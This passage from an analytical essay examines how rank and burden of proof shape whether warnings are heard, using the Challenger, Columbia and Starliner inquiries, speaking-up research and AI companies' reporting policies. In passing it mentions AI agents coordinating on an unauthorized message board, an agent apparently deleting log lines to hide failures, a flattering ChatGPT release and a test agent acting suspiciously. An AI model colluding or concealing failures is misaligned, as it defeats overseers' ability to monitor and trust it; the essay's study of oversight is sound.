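Stanco had a senior position but couldn't prevent the announcement, because others had the authority to make it. Their standing probably also helped the anomaly get as far as it did. If a doctoral student had produced the same numbers alone, a supervisor would likely have told the student to check the cables.

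It is harder to say whether announcing the result was wrong. The leaders described a measurement they couldn't explain, asked for help and had an answer within months. But the fault was in OPERA's own equipment, which outsiders could not easily inspect, so a longer internal search might have found it without the publicity. The people who wanted to wait also benefit from hindsight, since they would look timid if the result had held up.

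Autiero said that the collaboration had always had tensions and that media attention made them worse, according to *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (Commissariat, 2012), so the resignations may not have been simply a punishment for a false alarm. A junior physicist could still have concluded that it is safer to keep quiet about a strange result.

### When one company controls every gate

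Scientists who fail to persuade one gatekeeper can often try another. They can send a rejected paper to a different journal, and if one agency won't fund a study, another might. OPERA's leaders couldn't have settled the neutrino question alone, because four experiments at Gran Sasso were preparing to repeat the measurement that spring, according to Physics World.

In an AI company, the same few managers may control computing time, publication and the launch date. An engineer who can't get computing time to investigate an unreleased model can't take a transcript of its output to a competitor and ask for computing time there. Managers may also block publication, as Timnit Gebru found at Google.

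A given bias does less harm when people can try more than one gatekeeper. In the Nobel experiment, about 35% of reviewers would have let the paper through under Inoua's name and about 77% under Smith's. If one reviewer decides, Smith is more than twice as likely to succeed. If each can try three independent journals with one reviewer apiece, the chance of at least one success rises to about 72% for Inoua and 99% for Smith, and most of Smith's advantage disappears. At a company with a single triage desk, employees get only one try unless they know someone else to ask.

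Control of computing time can also make an early advantage grow. Merton observed that resources tended to go to scientists who already had recognition, and an AI company can move resources much faster than a university. A researcher who catches one real problem may get a larger share of the company's computers, which makes the next problem easier to catch. Giving more to people with a good record is reasonable, but after a few rounds the company can no longer tell how much of their success comes from skill and how much from the extra computers.

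AI companies also have some advantages over universities. An engineer with access to a model can often repeat a strange result the same afternoon, whereas OPERA had to wait for CERN to send a new beam. A company has more reason than a journal to get the answer right, because it may have to deal with the damage itself if it ignores a real fault in its model, while a journal seldom suffers for rejecting a good paper.

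## What accident inquiries found about ignored warnings

An official accident inquiry can question everyone who handled a warning and publish their names and job titles, which OpenAI did not do. Three inquiries into American spaceflight are especially relevant because NASA, like an AI company, decided for itself which warnings to pursue and when to launch. The space shuttles Challenger, in 1986, and Columbia, in 2003, were each lost with seven astronauts aboard. In 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it flew to the International Space Station, and NASA eventually returned it to Earth without its crew.

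### The night before Challenger

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). No booster had flown with its rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

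The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening from testimony. At about 8:45 p.m. the engineers began presenting their charts by telephone to managers at the launch site and at NASA's Marshall center, which oversaw the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. The main evidence was a flight at that temperature a year earlier, after which Boisjoly had seen jet-black soot beyond the first ring. Somebody replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. Asked to quantify the concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October.

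Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He added that the rule might keep NASA from launching until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" at the recommendation but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty.

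About ten engineers and four senior managers joined that discussion. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but each stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers decided to recommend launch. When NASA asked over the phone whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

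The objectors' low rank does not explain well why the managers failed to see the problem. Lund was a vice president, and Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, argued against launching as well. Rank mattered more at the end, when the engineers had no vote. Boisjoly accepted that managers were entitled to overrule him. Anyone who answered NASA's last question would have had to contradict their bosses in front of the company's biggest customer, which is close to what Detert and Edmondson's interviewees thought nobody should do.

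The customer's power may have mattered too, though witnesses disagreed. Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Mason testified that it made little difference to him, and that he thought such comments affected lower-level engineers more than managers.

### Who has to prove what

Before earlier launches, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Rogers Commission that he and his colleagues tried that evening to prove the booster would fail, and could not. He did not notice until days later that what they had to prove had been reversed.

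Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the engineers' evidence put the chance of a disastrous leak at 20%. A manager who launches unless somebody is 90% sure of disaster would launch, while a manager who waits unless somebody is 99% sure of safety would wait. With the same evidence, they would make opposite decisions about every risk between 1% and 90%, which is where most worrying evidence falls.

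Proving danger also takes time and equipment, so when doubters have to supply the proof, missing tests favor going ahead. If a cold joint fails one time in ten, three tests have only a 27% chance of showing a failure, and it takes 22 tests to reach a 90% chance. Thiokol's engineers had only an afternoon to prove the danger. Mulloy could point to two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although those used a test device rather than a real booster joint.

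Even with more time, the engineers could not have proved that every joint would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five joints had held. Anyone who claimed to have proved that all of them would fail would have been wrong, even though the shuttle was lost.

The flight records supported a stronger argument than the one the engineers made. The night before Challenger launched, the discussion centered on flights with O-ring damage, which had launched in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights. Of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or warmer, 3 had heat damage, compared with all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line afterwards makes the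 evidence look a little stronger than it is, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Better analysis might have helped the engineers more than higher rank.

Thiokol might also have done better by asking only to wait for a warmer afternoon. Its recommendation sounded to Mulloy like a permanent rule that could ground the shuttle for months, and a short delay would have been much easier to grant.

### How damage became acceptable

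The boosters' designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one O-ring by 0.053 inches. NASA and Thiokol kept flying, and as the evidence of damage grew, they raised the amount they considered acceptable. One technical argument for this was that Thiokol had cut up to 0.125 inches out of rings and found that they still sealed, so a ring could apparently survive more than twice the worst erosion yet seen in that type of joint. But those tests could not show why the gas was getting through, or how much worse the problem might be in the cold.

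The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. A team finds a problem the design was supposed to rule out, studies it and decides the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the decision. The team then judges the next problem against what it has already accepted instead of the original design.

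Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, although many people believed they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She found that the engineers had come to accept the damage too, and Boisjoly's testimony supports her account. One of his charts that night set out the reasons for continuing to fly. He called part of it his "comfort basis" for flying under normal conditions, and he objected to this launch because of the unusual cold.

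The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. A shuttle with a 3% chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely about 48% of the time. Its team would grow more confident with each safe flight, even though the risk stayed the same.

Normalization doesn't explain everyone's behavior. At Marshall, the engineer Leon Ray called the unchanged joint design unacceptable in October 1977. He wrote two more warnings, which his boss, the branch chief John Miller, signed and sent to his superior in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Ray's rank can't easily explain the lack of reply, since the memos went out under Miller's name. In 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup for the first. It reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the shuttle, but shuttle flights continued.

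To explain why people at the top knew so little, Vaughan pointed to structural secrecy. Each level of management passed a summary to the next, and the rules determined what belonged in it, so important facts could disappear along the way even if nobody hid them. In July 1985 NASA had placed a launch constraint on the joint, a formal bar to flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. On the eve of the launch, the information was distributed like this:

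| NASA's level | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol's engineers and managers | The earlier damage, the engineers' objection and the managers' reversal |
| III | Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz | The earlier damage, the objection and the reversal, but not what Thiokol had discussed in private |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle program manager | Nothing about the constraint, the waivers or the objection |
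| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing about the constraint, the waivers or the objection |

Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone at about 11:30 that night, minutes after the argument with Thiokol ended. He reported that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. NASA's launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy considered the O-rings a Level III matter that had been settled at his level. Similarly, news of the message board at OpenAI reached people below the company's leaders but not the leaders themselves.

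Structural secrecy helps explain that call, but people also made choices. Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich that afternoon, and Reinartz decided against it. The commission was harder on the managers than Vaughan was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell senior officials.

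### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

On January 16, 2003, less than 90 seconds after Columbia launched, a piece of foam about two feet long broke off the fuel tank. It struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2011). Launch cameras recorded the impact but not the damage, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The accident board's account, which Spaceflight Now published, describes three requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Bob Page, who led the group examining the launch film, made the first request to Wayne Hale, a manager who had a top-secret clearance and knew how to ask the military. Hale agreed to look into it. A manager at a contractor made the second request to a senior NASA manager, who also contacted the Defense Department. Rodney Rocha, an engineer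 who helped lead the team assessing the strike, made the third in an email to a manager in the engineering directorate.

On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of the mission, heard that someone had asked the military for pictures. She asked several senior colleagues whether they had a requirement for them. None said yes, and Ham had the request cancelled. Nobody asked the engineers assessing the strike. Because Rocha had gone through the engineering directorate instead of the people running the flight, managers thought the pictures were something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible but never sent it. He later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

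The burden of proof was circular this time, because Rocha's team could not get pictures of the wing without first showing that it was badly damaged, and they needed the pictures to show that. The engineer who found the deleted log lines would face the same problem if a manager required proof that the agent was hiding its failures before approving computing time to rerun the jobs.

Rank explains more here than it does for Challenger. Members of Rocha's team told investigators that they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed the point. The board also found that an informal chain of command had formed alongside the official one. Managers relied on a respected specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who assured them that the foam did not endanger the flight. Like the bomber pilots in Torrance's study, he had influence outside his own field, since he was not an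 expert on the material at the wing's front edge, where the foam had made the hole.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that the NASA safety staff who were supposed to catch such mistakes often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools to get it.

Still, the first two requests went from one manager to another, and they failed too. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, so the strike looked routine. NASA was also trying to finish a major stage of the space station by February 2004, and grounding the shuttle over foam would have ruined that plan. Ham also thought nobody could do much about a damaged wing in orbit.

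Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told senators that managers had "missed signals" when they rejected offers of satellite images, according to CBS News' *Missed Signals In Columbia Tragedy*. Furniss reported that it was not yet known whether the images would have changed the outcome. The board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very difficult but might have been possible if NASA had found the damage early.

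### Objectors with authority

Starliner carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams into orbit on June 5, 2024, for a mission of eight to 14 days. As the spacecraft approached the space station, five thrusters failed and it temporarily could not fully control its movement. Four of the thrusters recovered and it docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts should ride home in it.

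NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, for a report on the Starliner failure released in February 2026, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. The people who felt ignored were often senior. A passage from the report, quoted in Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), lists among them the space station program, the directorate that runs flights, and the technical authorities, who review engineering and safety independently of the programs. All had a recognized part in the decision, but they thought the leaders of the Commercial Crew Program, which managed Starliner for NASA, had made up their minds before hearing everyone.

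Some people gave up. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." They seem to have felt that objecting was futile, more than they feared doing it. Other interviewees remembered yelling. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return.

NASA's governance process nevertheless forced further analysis, Boeing changed some key staff, and the discussions improved. In August NASA decided to bring the astronauts home on a SpaceX Dragon capsule, as the objectors had wanted. Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident with Edmondson and Richard Bohmer, sees many of the same problems in both cases. The difference in outcome is just as important. Starliner's critics had months instead of an evening, the authority to demand more data, and another spacecraft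 available.

Some of those involved felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025), Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's safety advisory panel, described the problem slightly differently, as a choice between two plans. NASA could plan to return the crew on Starliner and work toward proving it safe, or it could plan to use another vehicle unless engineers learned how to stop the failures from recurring. Engineers might run the same tests under either plan, but the plans would lead to different decisions if the results were inconclusive, as they were that August. Precourt thought NASA should have adopted the second plan from the start, but many people believed it was following the first.

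Several leaders had worked on the shuttle, whose crews often had no other way home. The investigators suggested that the confusion may have arisen partly because these leaders still assumed that accepting the risk was the only realistic course.

Schedule pressure had built up long before the Starliner flight. For 41 of the 60 months before it, the program was within six months of a planned launch date, so a concern raised in a random month would probably have come when a launch seemed near. NASA also badly wanted a second company able to carry crews. Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that witnesses thought the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

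Boeing and NASA had seen thrusters fail on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights to orbit. Investigators had often stopped at the direct cause or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. This looks much like the early history of the space shuttle's O-rings.

The evidence about dissent consists mainly of anonymous recollections. It shows how people felt about the meetings, but not how often managers accepted an engineer's objection or whether they treated senior people's objections differently. Isaacman was not running NASA during the flight, so he risked little by judging its leadership harshly. But he accepted that NASA shared responsibility with Boeing, and he ordered the report released with redactions.

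### The warnings that came to nothing

Others besides Boisjoly gave warnings before Challenger's launch. Rockwell, another contractor, was worried that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly, and McDonald raised both the ice and the rough seas after losing the argument about the O-rings. Neither the ice nor the seas destroyed the shuttle. If the O-rings had held and falling ice had caused a disaster, people would now study Rockwell's warning and might pay little attention to Boisjoly's.

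Both shuttle inquiries counted earlier damage that had been harmless. The Rogers Commission's comparison included every flight before Challenger, and the Columbia board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Foam from the same part of the tank had broken away on at least six earlier flights, all of which returned safely. Those safe returns were only mildly reassuring, because even if one such foam loss in ten destroyed a shuttle, six in a row would be harmless 53% of the time.

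Neither inquiry appears to have counted earlier objections. Hardy testified that the argument with Thiokol was not unusual for a discussion about whether a shuttle was ready to fly. It would help to know how many engineers had opposed earlier launches, how many were overruled, and what happened on those flights. There was certainly a lot to worry about. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 4,222 shuttle components were in the most critical categories, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them.

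Whether NASA should have deferred to such objections depends on how often they were right and how long a delay each required. Suppose one objection in 20 was right. If each meant waiting a day for better weather, NASA would have lost 20 days to save a crew, which would clearly have been worthwhile. If each had stopped launches from late January until April, as Mulloy feared, the delays would have totaled more than three years. A manager could reasonably agree to wait a day on evidence too weak to justify a long grounding.

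Starliner is a useful check on hindsight because the feared disaster never happened. The empty capsule landed safely in September 2024, and a crew would presumably have survived the same descent. But according to the investigators, one more thruster failure on the affected axis would have killed the crew. The investigators considered how little margin the capsule had, whereas someone who judged the objectors only by the landing might call their warning a false alarm.

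Tribou reports in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the safety advisory panel at first commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission. By December 2025, after more had come out, the panel was criticizing NASA for not declaring a mishap or close call during the flight, which had left people unsure who owned the risk and who could decide. The two views are compatible, since NASA could reach a good decision through a bad process. Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the choice not to declare a mishap, and that the program had at first investigated itself.

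Engineers still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures when the report came out, according to Aerospace America. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that NASA plans another flight with cargo only and will not put astronauts aboard until 2028.

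## Ways to make investigation depend less on rank

Hospitals, airlines and NASA have spent decades trying to get warnings from junior people to those who can act on them. Researchers have mostly studied ways to persuade people to speak up. In the earlier example with 100 concerns from each group, persuading people to speak up would have closed only about a quarter of the gap in investigations.

### Training people to speak up

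In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. They randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. In the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist each did something the participants had reason to question. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three situations.

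A trial this small can miss a useful effect. O'Donovan and McAuliffe's *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020) reports that only 25% of participants challenged the fellow anesthesiologist. If 25% of untrained people speak up, training would have to raise that figure to about 57% for a trial with about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

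Participants were also reluctant to challenge the nurse, who had no authority over them, so fear of superiors can't have been the only obstacle. In discussions afterwards, they often mentioned uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and expected repercussions. An assertiveness workshop does little for an engineer who isn't sure whether missing log lines matter. A second opinion, which participants said helped, would be more useful to that engineer.

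Pian-Smith and colleagues ran a similar workshop and did see anesthesiologists speak up more, but they had told participants beforehand that they would have chances to practice. Across the 14 hospital programs that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, results were mixed and few researchers had objective measures. In one program, interns watched videos of senior doctors describing how they had struggled to be assertive as interns. The interns' attitudes to speaking up to seniors improved, but their behavior in practical exercises did not improve significantly.

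In *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces*, Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021) reviewed 34 studies and found most of them inconclusive. One experiment compared ordinary teamwork training with assertiveness training. The assertiveness training made both doctors and nurses in anesthesia more likely to speak up, but doctors spoke up more than nurses both before and after it. A company could therefore train everyone, see more reports, and still have the same gap between ranks.

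Leaders can also undo a program. Jones and colleagues describe a forum meant to let staff raise problems safely, which researchers studied at 25 sites. At each of the seven sites where it failed, a leader, usually a physician or the practice manager, had refused to give up control of the agenda or had suppressed criticism.

Some hospitals have tried to make it simpler to escalate a concern. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes a chart that nursing staff could use to do so. The evaluation was encouraging, but it relied on a voluntary survey, and staff who liked the chart may have been more likely to answer. An AI company could make such a chart in an afternoon, so it could reasonably try one without strong evidence.

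Airlines' crew resource management training teaches captains to invite challenges and juniors to make them. In *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found that trainees liked the training and that it had large effects on their attitudes and behavior. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power, found mixed effects on learning and behavior and could not establish whether the training had improved safety.

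Accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether training reduces them. If one flight in a million ended in a serious accident and training halved that rate, researchers would need about 47 million flights with the training and another 47 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. AI companies will have the same difficulty with serious incidents, so they would do better to measure how many anomalies staff report and what happens to each report.

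### Repeating a colleague's point

A colleague can help someone who has spoken up by repeating the point and crediting whoever made it. Kristin Bain and colleagues called this amplification in a 2021 paper and found in experiments that it raised the status of both people. Amplification should be especially useful for warnings, because McClean and colleagues found that people gain no status from giving them.

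In a launch meeting, a senior engineer might say, "I'd like to go back to what our contractor found in the logs." This takes the senior engineer almost no effort, and the contractor doesn't have to interrupt anyone. But a senior person's support doesn't replace an investigation, and agreement adds no evidence. If five colleagues repeat a claim that rests on one transcript, the company still has only one transcript. A colleague who reruns the job and sees the same behavior helps much more.

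Amplification also favors people who have friends at the company, as the security analyst Patrick Wardle did at OpenAI. To reduce this advantage, a company could assign a second reader to every report, so that even a contractor who knows nobody would have one colleague who had opened the transcript. Second readings of 40 reports a week, at 15 minutes each, would take ten hours.

### Reporting to people with no stake in the answer

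In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The accident helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts may call them for details, but they remove their names before sharing the report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

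NASA collects safety reports from pilots, but it cannot fine them or suspend their licenses, and it loses nothing if a flight runs late. People who later read a report don't see the captain's name, so they can't defer to it. An AI company could do something similar by having a small team outside model development receive reports, remove names and job levels, and pass the reports on for triage.

Removing names protects reporters less in an AI company than in aviation, because tens of thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while perhaps three people had access to a particular transcript. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, and NASA can't order anyone to fix it. NASA's reporting system has collected well over a million reports, so people do use it, but the accidents it has prevented are as hard to count as those prevented by crew training.

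AIWI, the whistleblower support group, runs a similar service called Third Opinion for AI company insiders who aren't sure that they have found a problem. They can put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An engineer with three odd transcripts would find it hard to describe them usefully without giving away anything about an unreleased model.

### Giving someone else the final say

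The board that investigated the loss of Columbia wanted to stop program managers from waiving safety requirements themselves, as NASA's booster manager had done before Challenger. It recommended that an engineering authority with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule decide all requests to waive technical requirements. NASA created an independent technical authority in response, and later versions of it took part in the decisions about Boeing's Starliner.

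In the Starliner case, the people in those roles felt ignored despite their independence, but they could demand more analysis and eventually got the decision they wanted. One case can't establish how often the arrangement works.

AI companies have mostly stopped short of giving internal safety bodies authority that executives cannot override. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' approval.

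An independent authority at an AI company would also need its own computing time, so that it wouldn't have to ask for it from the team whose model it was investigating. Its incentives might also make it too cautious, since it would be blamed for an accident but not credited for an early launch. A company could counter this by recording what it lost from each delay and what the authority learned during it.

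### What OpenAI changed

After releasing the flattering version of ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch and to explicitly approve each new model's behavior before release. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who weighs their concerns against good A/B test results. If that person is under pressure to launch, a famous tester's doubts may still count for more than a newcomer's. Each tester could write down a verdict before hearing anyone else's, which would at least prevent the famous tester from influencing the others.

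After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule, under which staff pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false. A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of shifting the burden of proof this way. Suppose 5 of 100 severe alerts are real. In half an hour, staff can prove that 70 are false and one is real, leaving 29 unclear.

| After 30 minutes | Alerts | Real problems | If staff continue until someone proves danger | If staff pause until someone proves a false alarm |
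|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven false | 70 | 0 | Continue | Continue |
| Unclear | 29 | 4 | Continue | Pause |
| Proven real | 1 | 1 | Pause | Pause |

A default to pause stops four more real problems but causes 25 unnecessary pauses. If each unnecessary pause loses six hours of work, that is 150 hours, or about 38 for each extra problem stopped. That is a small loss if an agent may be breaking into another company's systems. It may be too much if an agent may be cheating on a spreadsheet exercise, which is a good reason to limit the rule to severe alerts.

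The default matters because people who can't settle an argument tend to follow whoever is more senior. Under the new rule, a researcher who wants to keep a test running has to justify continuing. An on-call engineer who wants to stop it can cite the rule and doesn't need a reputation for good judgment.

Rank could still affect what counts as conclusive. A well-known researcher might join the call after 20 minutes and explain that the agent is only doing what the test rewards. The on-call staff who let the ExploitGym test continue in June had a similar explanation. They had shown where the suspicious activity came from, but not that it was harmless. If OpenAI counts an alert as false whenever somebody can explain it, the new rule might not have stopped that test either. The company could close this gap by requiring evidence that the on-call staff can check for themselves.

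The pause rule covers alerts from software, while the mandatory escalation triggers that OpenAI is drawing up will also cover what employees notice. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, so the message board that a team saw in May would probably have qualified, without a junior employee having to persuade anyone that it was serious.

Fixed triggers work best for behavior somebody has already thought of. Before May, few people would have listed a message board as a trigger, and missing log lines may not be listed now. When OpenAI described these changes in August 2026, it was still developing the triggers, clarifying who could make which decisions, and building software to end a test if nobody answered a page.

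### Where a formal report goes

An employee can also report a concern outside the usual chain of command. OpenAI has published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), and Anthropic has published a narrower policy. Most of the table's Anthropic column comes from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic has since updated its policy, so some details may have changed.

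| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns covered | Any good-faith concern that its AI could harm customers, others or society | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks |
| Who receives a report | The Compliance team, which consults experts on the subject | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
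| Anonymous reports | Yes, and staff can reply without learning who sent the report | Yes, through an outside company's software |
| What the reporter learns | Compliance tells people who report anonymously when its review has ended | No published deadline for a reply |

Anthropic's arrangement sends a report to a senior technical person without a manager summarizing it first. In December 2025 that person was Jared Kaplan, a company founder. A founder can get an investigation started quickly but also has a stake in the company's models succeeding. OpenAI's Compliance team has less of a stake, but it may need help to understand a transcript, and the obvious expert could be someone on the team that trained the model.

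OpenAI wants staff to discuss most safety concerns in the course of ordinary work and to go to Compliance if that doesn't seem enough. Compliance then checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can escalate the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation.

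That check could have helped in July 2026, when the leaders who dealt with the compromised software store didn't know about the agents' message board. It would have done less for the two employees who emailed executives about missing monitoring. Those executives had read the warning and had the authority to decide, so Compliance might have found nothing wrong with the process.

OpenAI's policy sets its firmest deadlines for reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment. The company aims to acknowledge those reports within two business days and send an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns, so an engineer who reports missing log lines might wait longer for an answer than one who reports a false expense claim.

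In a footnote to the part of the policy about misconduct, OpenAI asks contractors to take non-urgent concerns to their own employer first if no OpenAI employee is involved. A contractor who grades a model's answers could easily think that this also covers strange behavior by the model. The contractor's employer would then decide whether OpenAI heard about it, and an employer that depends on OpenAI's business may not want to pass on bad news.

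Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels for concerns that don't involve a breach of the company's rules: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. A concern about the missing log lines would probably go to the forum, where colleagues can see who posted it and may decide whether to reply based on the poster's reputation.

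Google and Meta had not published full policies by mid-2026. Meta was developing a procedure that would send reports about AI risks to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, with an option to remain anonymous. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google all said that the people handling such reports could start an investigation, even of senior managers, without asking for approval. This was the most favorable answer available, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it is true.

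### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings use 29 criteria, drawn mainly from an international standard, guidelines for business and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The institute scores companies from 0 to 10 on each, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gives zero where it finds no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The other four companies averaged 0.5 or less.

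The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, yet OpenAI's policy describes it, and AIWI had praised the same feature in the company's 2024 policy. Full marks on this criterion would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days, although that target doesn't apply to AI safety concerns.

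In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive public policy from any leading AI company. OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But people still had no way to appeal the outcome, and it was unclear how independent Compliance was from executives. AIWI had shared its criticisms with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy.

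A good policy may still make little difference to whose concerns are heard. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting system works, which includes tracking the outcomes of reports, the length of investigations and the satisfaction of people who report. AIWI gives Anthropic credit for promising to monitor compliance with its policy, but the company had not explained what it would measure. Hospitals have run controlled trials of training in speaking up, though many of these trials are weak. AI companies have published no comparable results for their reporting channels.

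The institute also suggests that companies survey their staff, and considers it a good sign if at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company would need to break the results down by job level. If 80% of employees agreed but only 30% of contractors did, and contractors made up a fifth of the workforce, the company would still reach 70%.

### Legal protection and outside auditors

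California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in Illinois's SB 315.

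SB 53 covers employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, so it may not help a product engineer who finds missing log lines by accident, or a contractor who notices them while grading transcripts. According to AIWI, OpenAI appears to interpret this category broadly, because anyone there can use the anonymous line. But when OpenAI published its revised policy in January 2026, it had not explicitly committed to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to company directors that the law requires.

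Protection elsewhere in the United States is uneven. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company. Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act by January 2026. AIWI therefore recommends talking to a lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally.

AIWI supports this advice with two figures about the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. About 75% of people in successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The figures describe different groups, so they don't show that reporting internally first makes retaliation about six times as likely, as they would if the groups were the same. A company also can't easily punish someone for a tip it doesn't know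 about, and people whose employer fixed the problem had little reason to go to the SEC. The advice makes sense for someone who suspects executives of a cover-up, but an engineer with three odd transcripts should be able to mention them right away without calling a lawyer.

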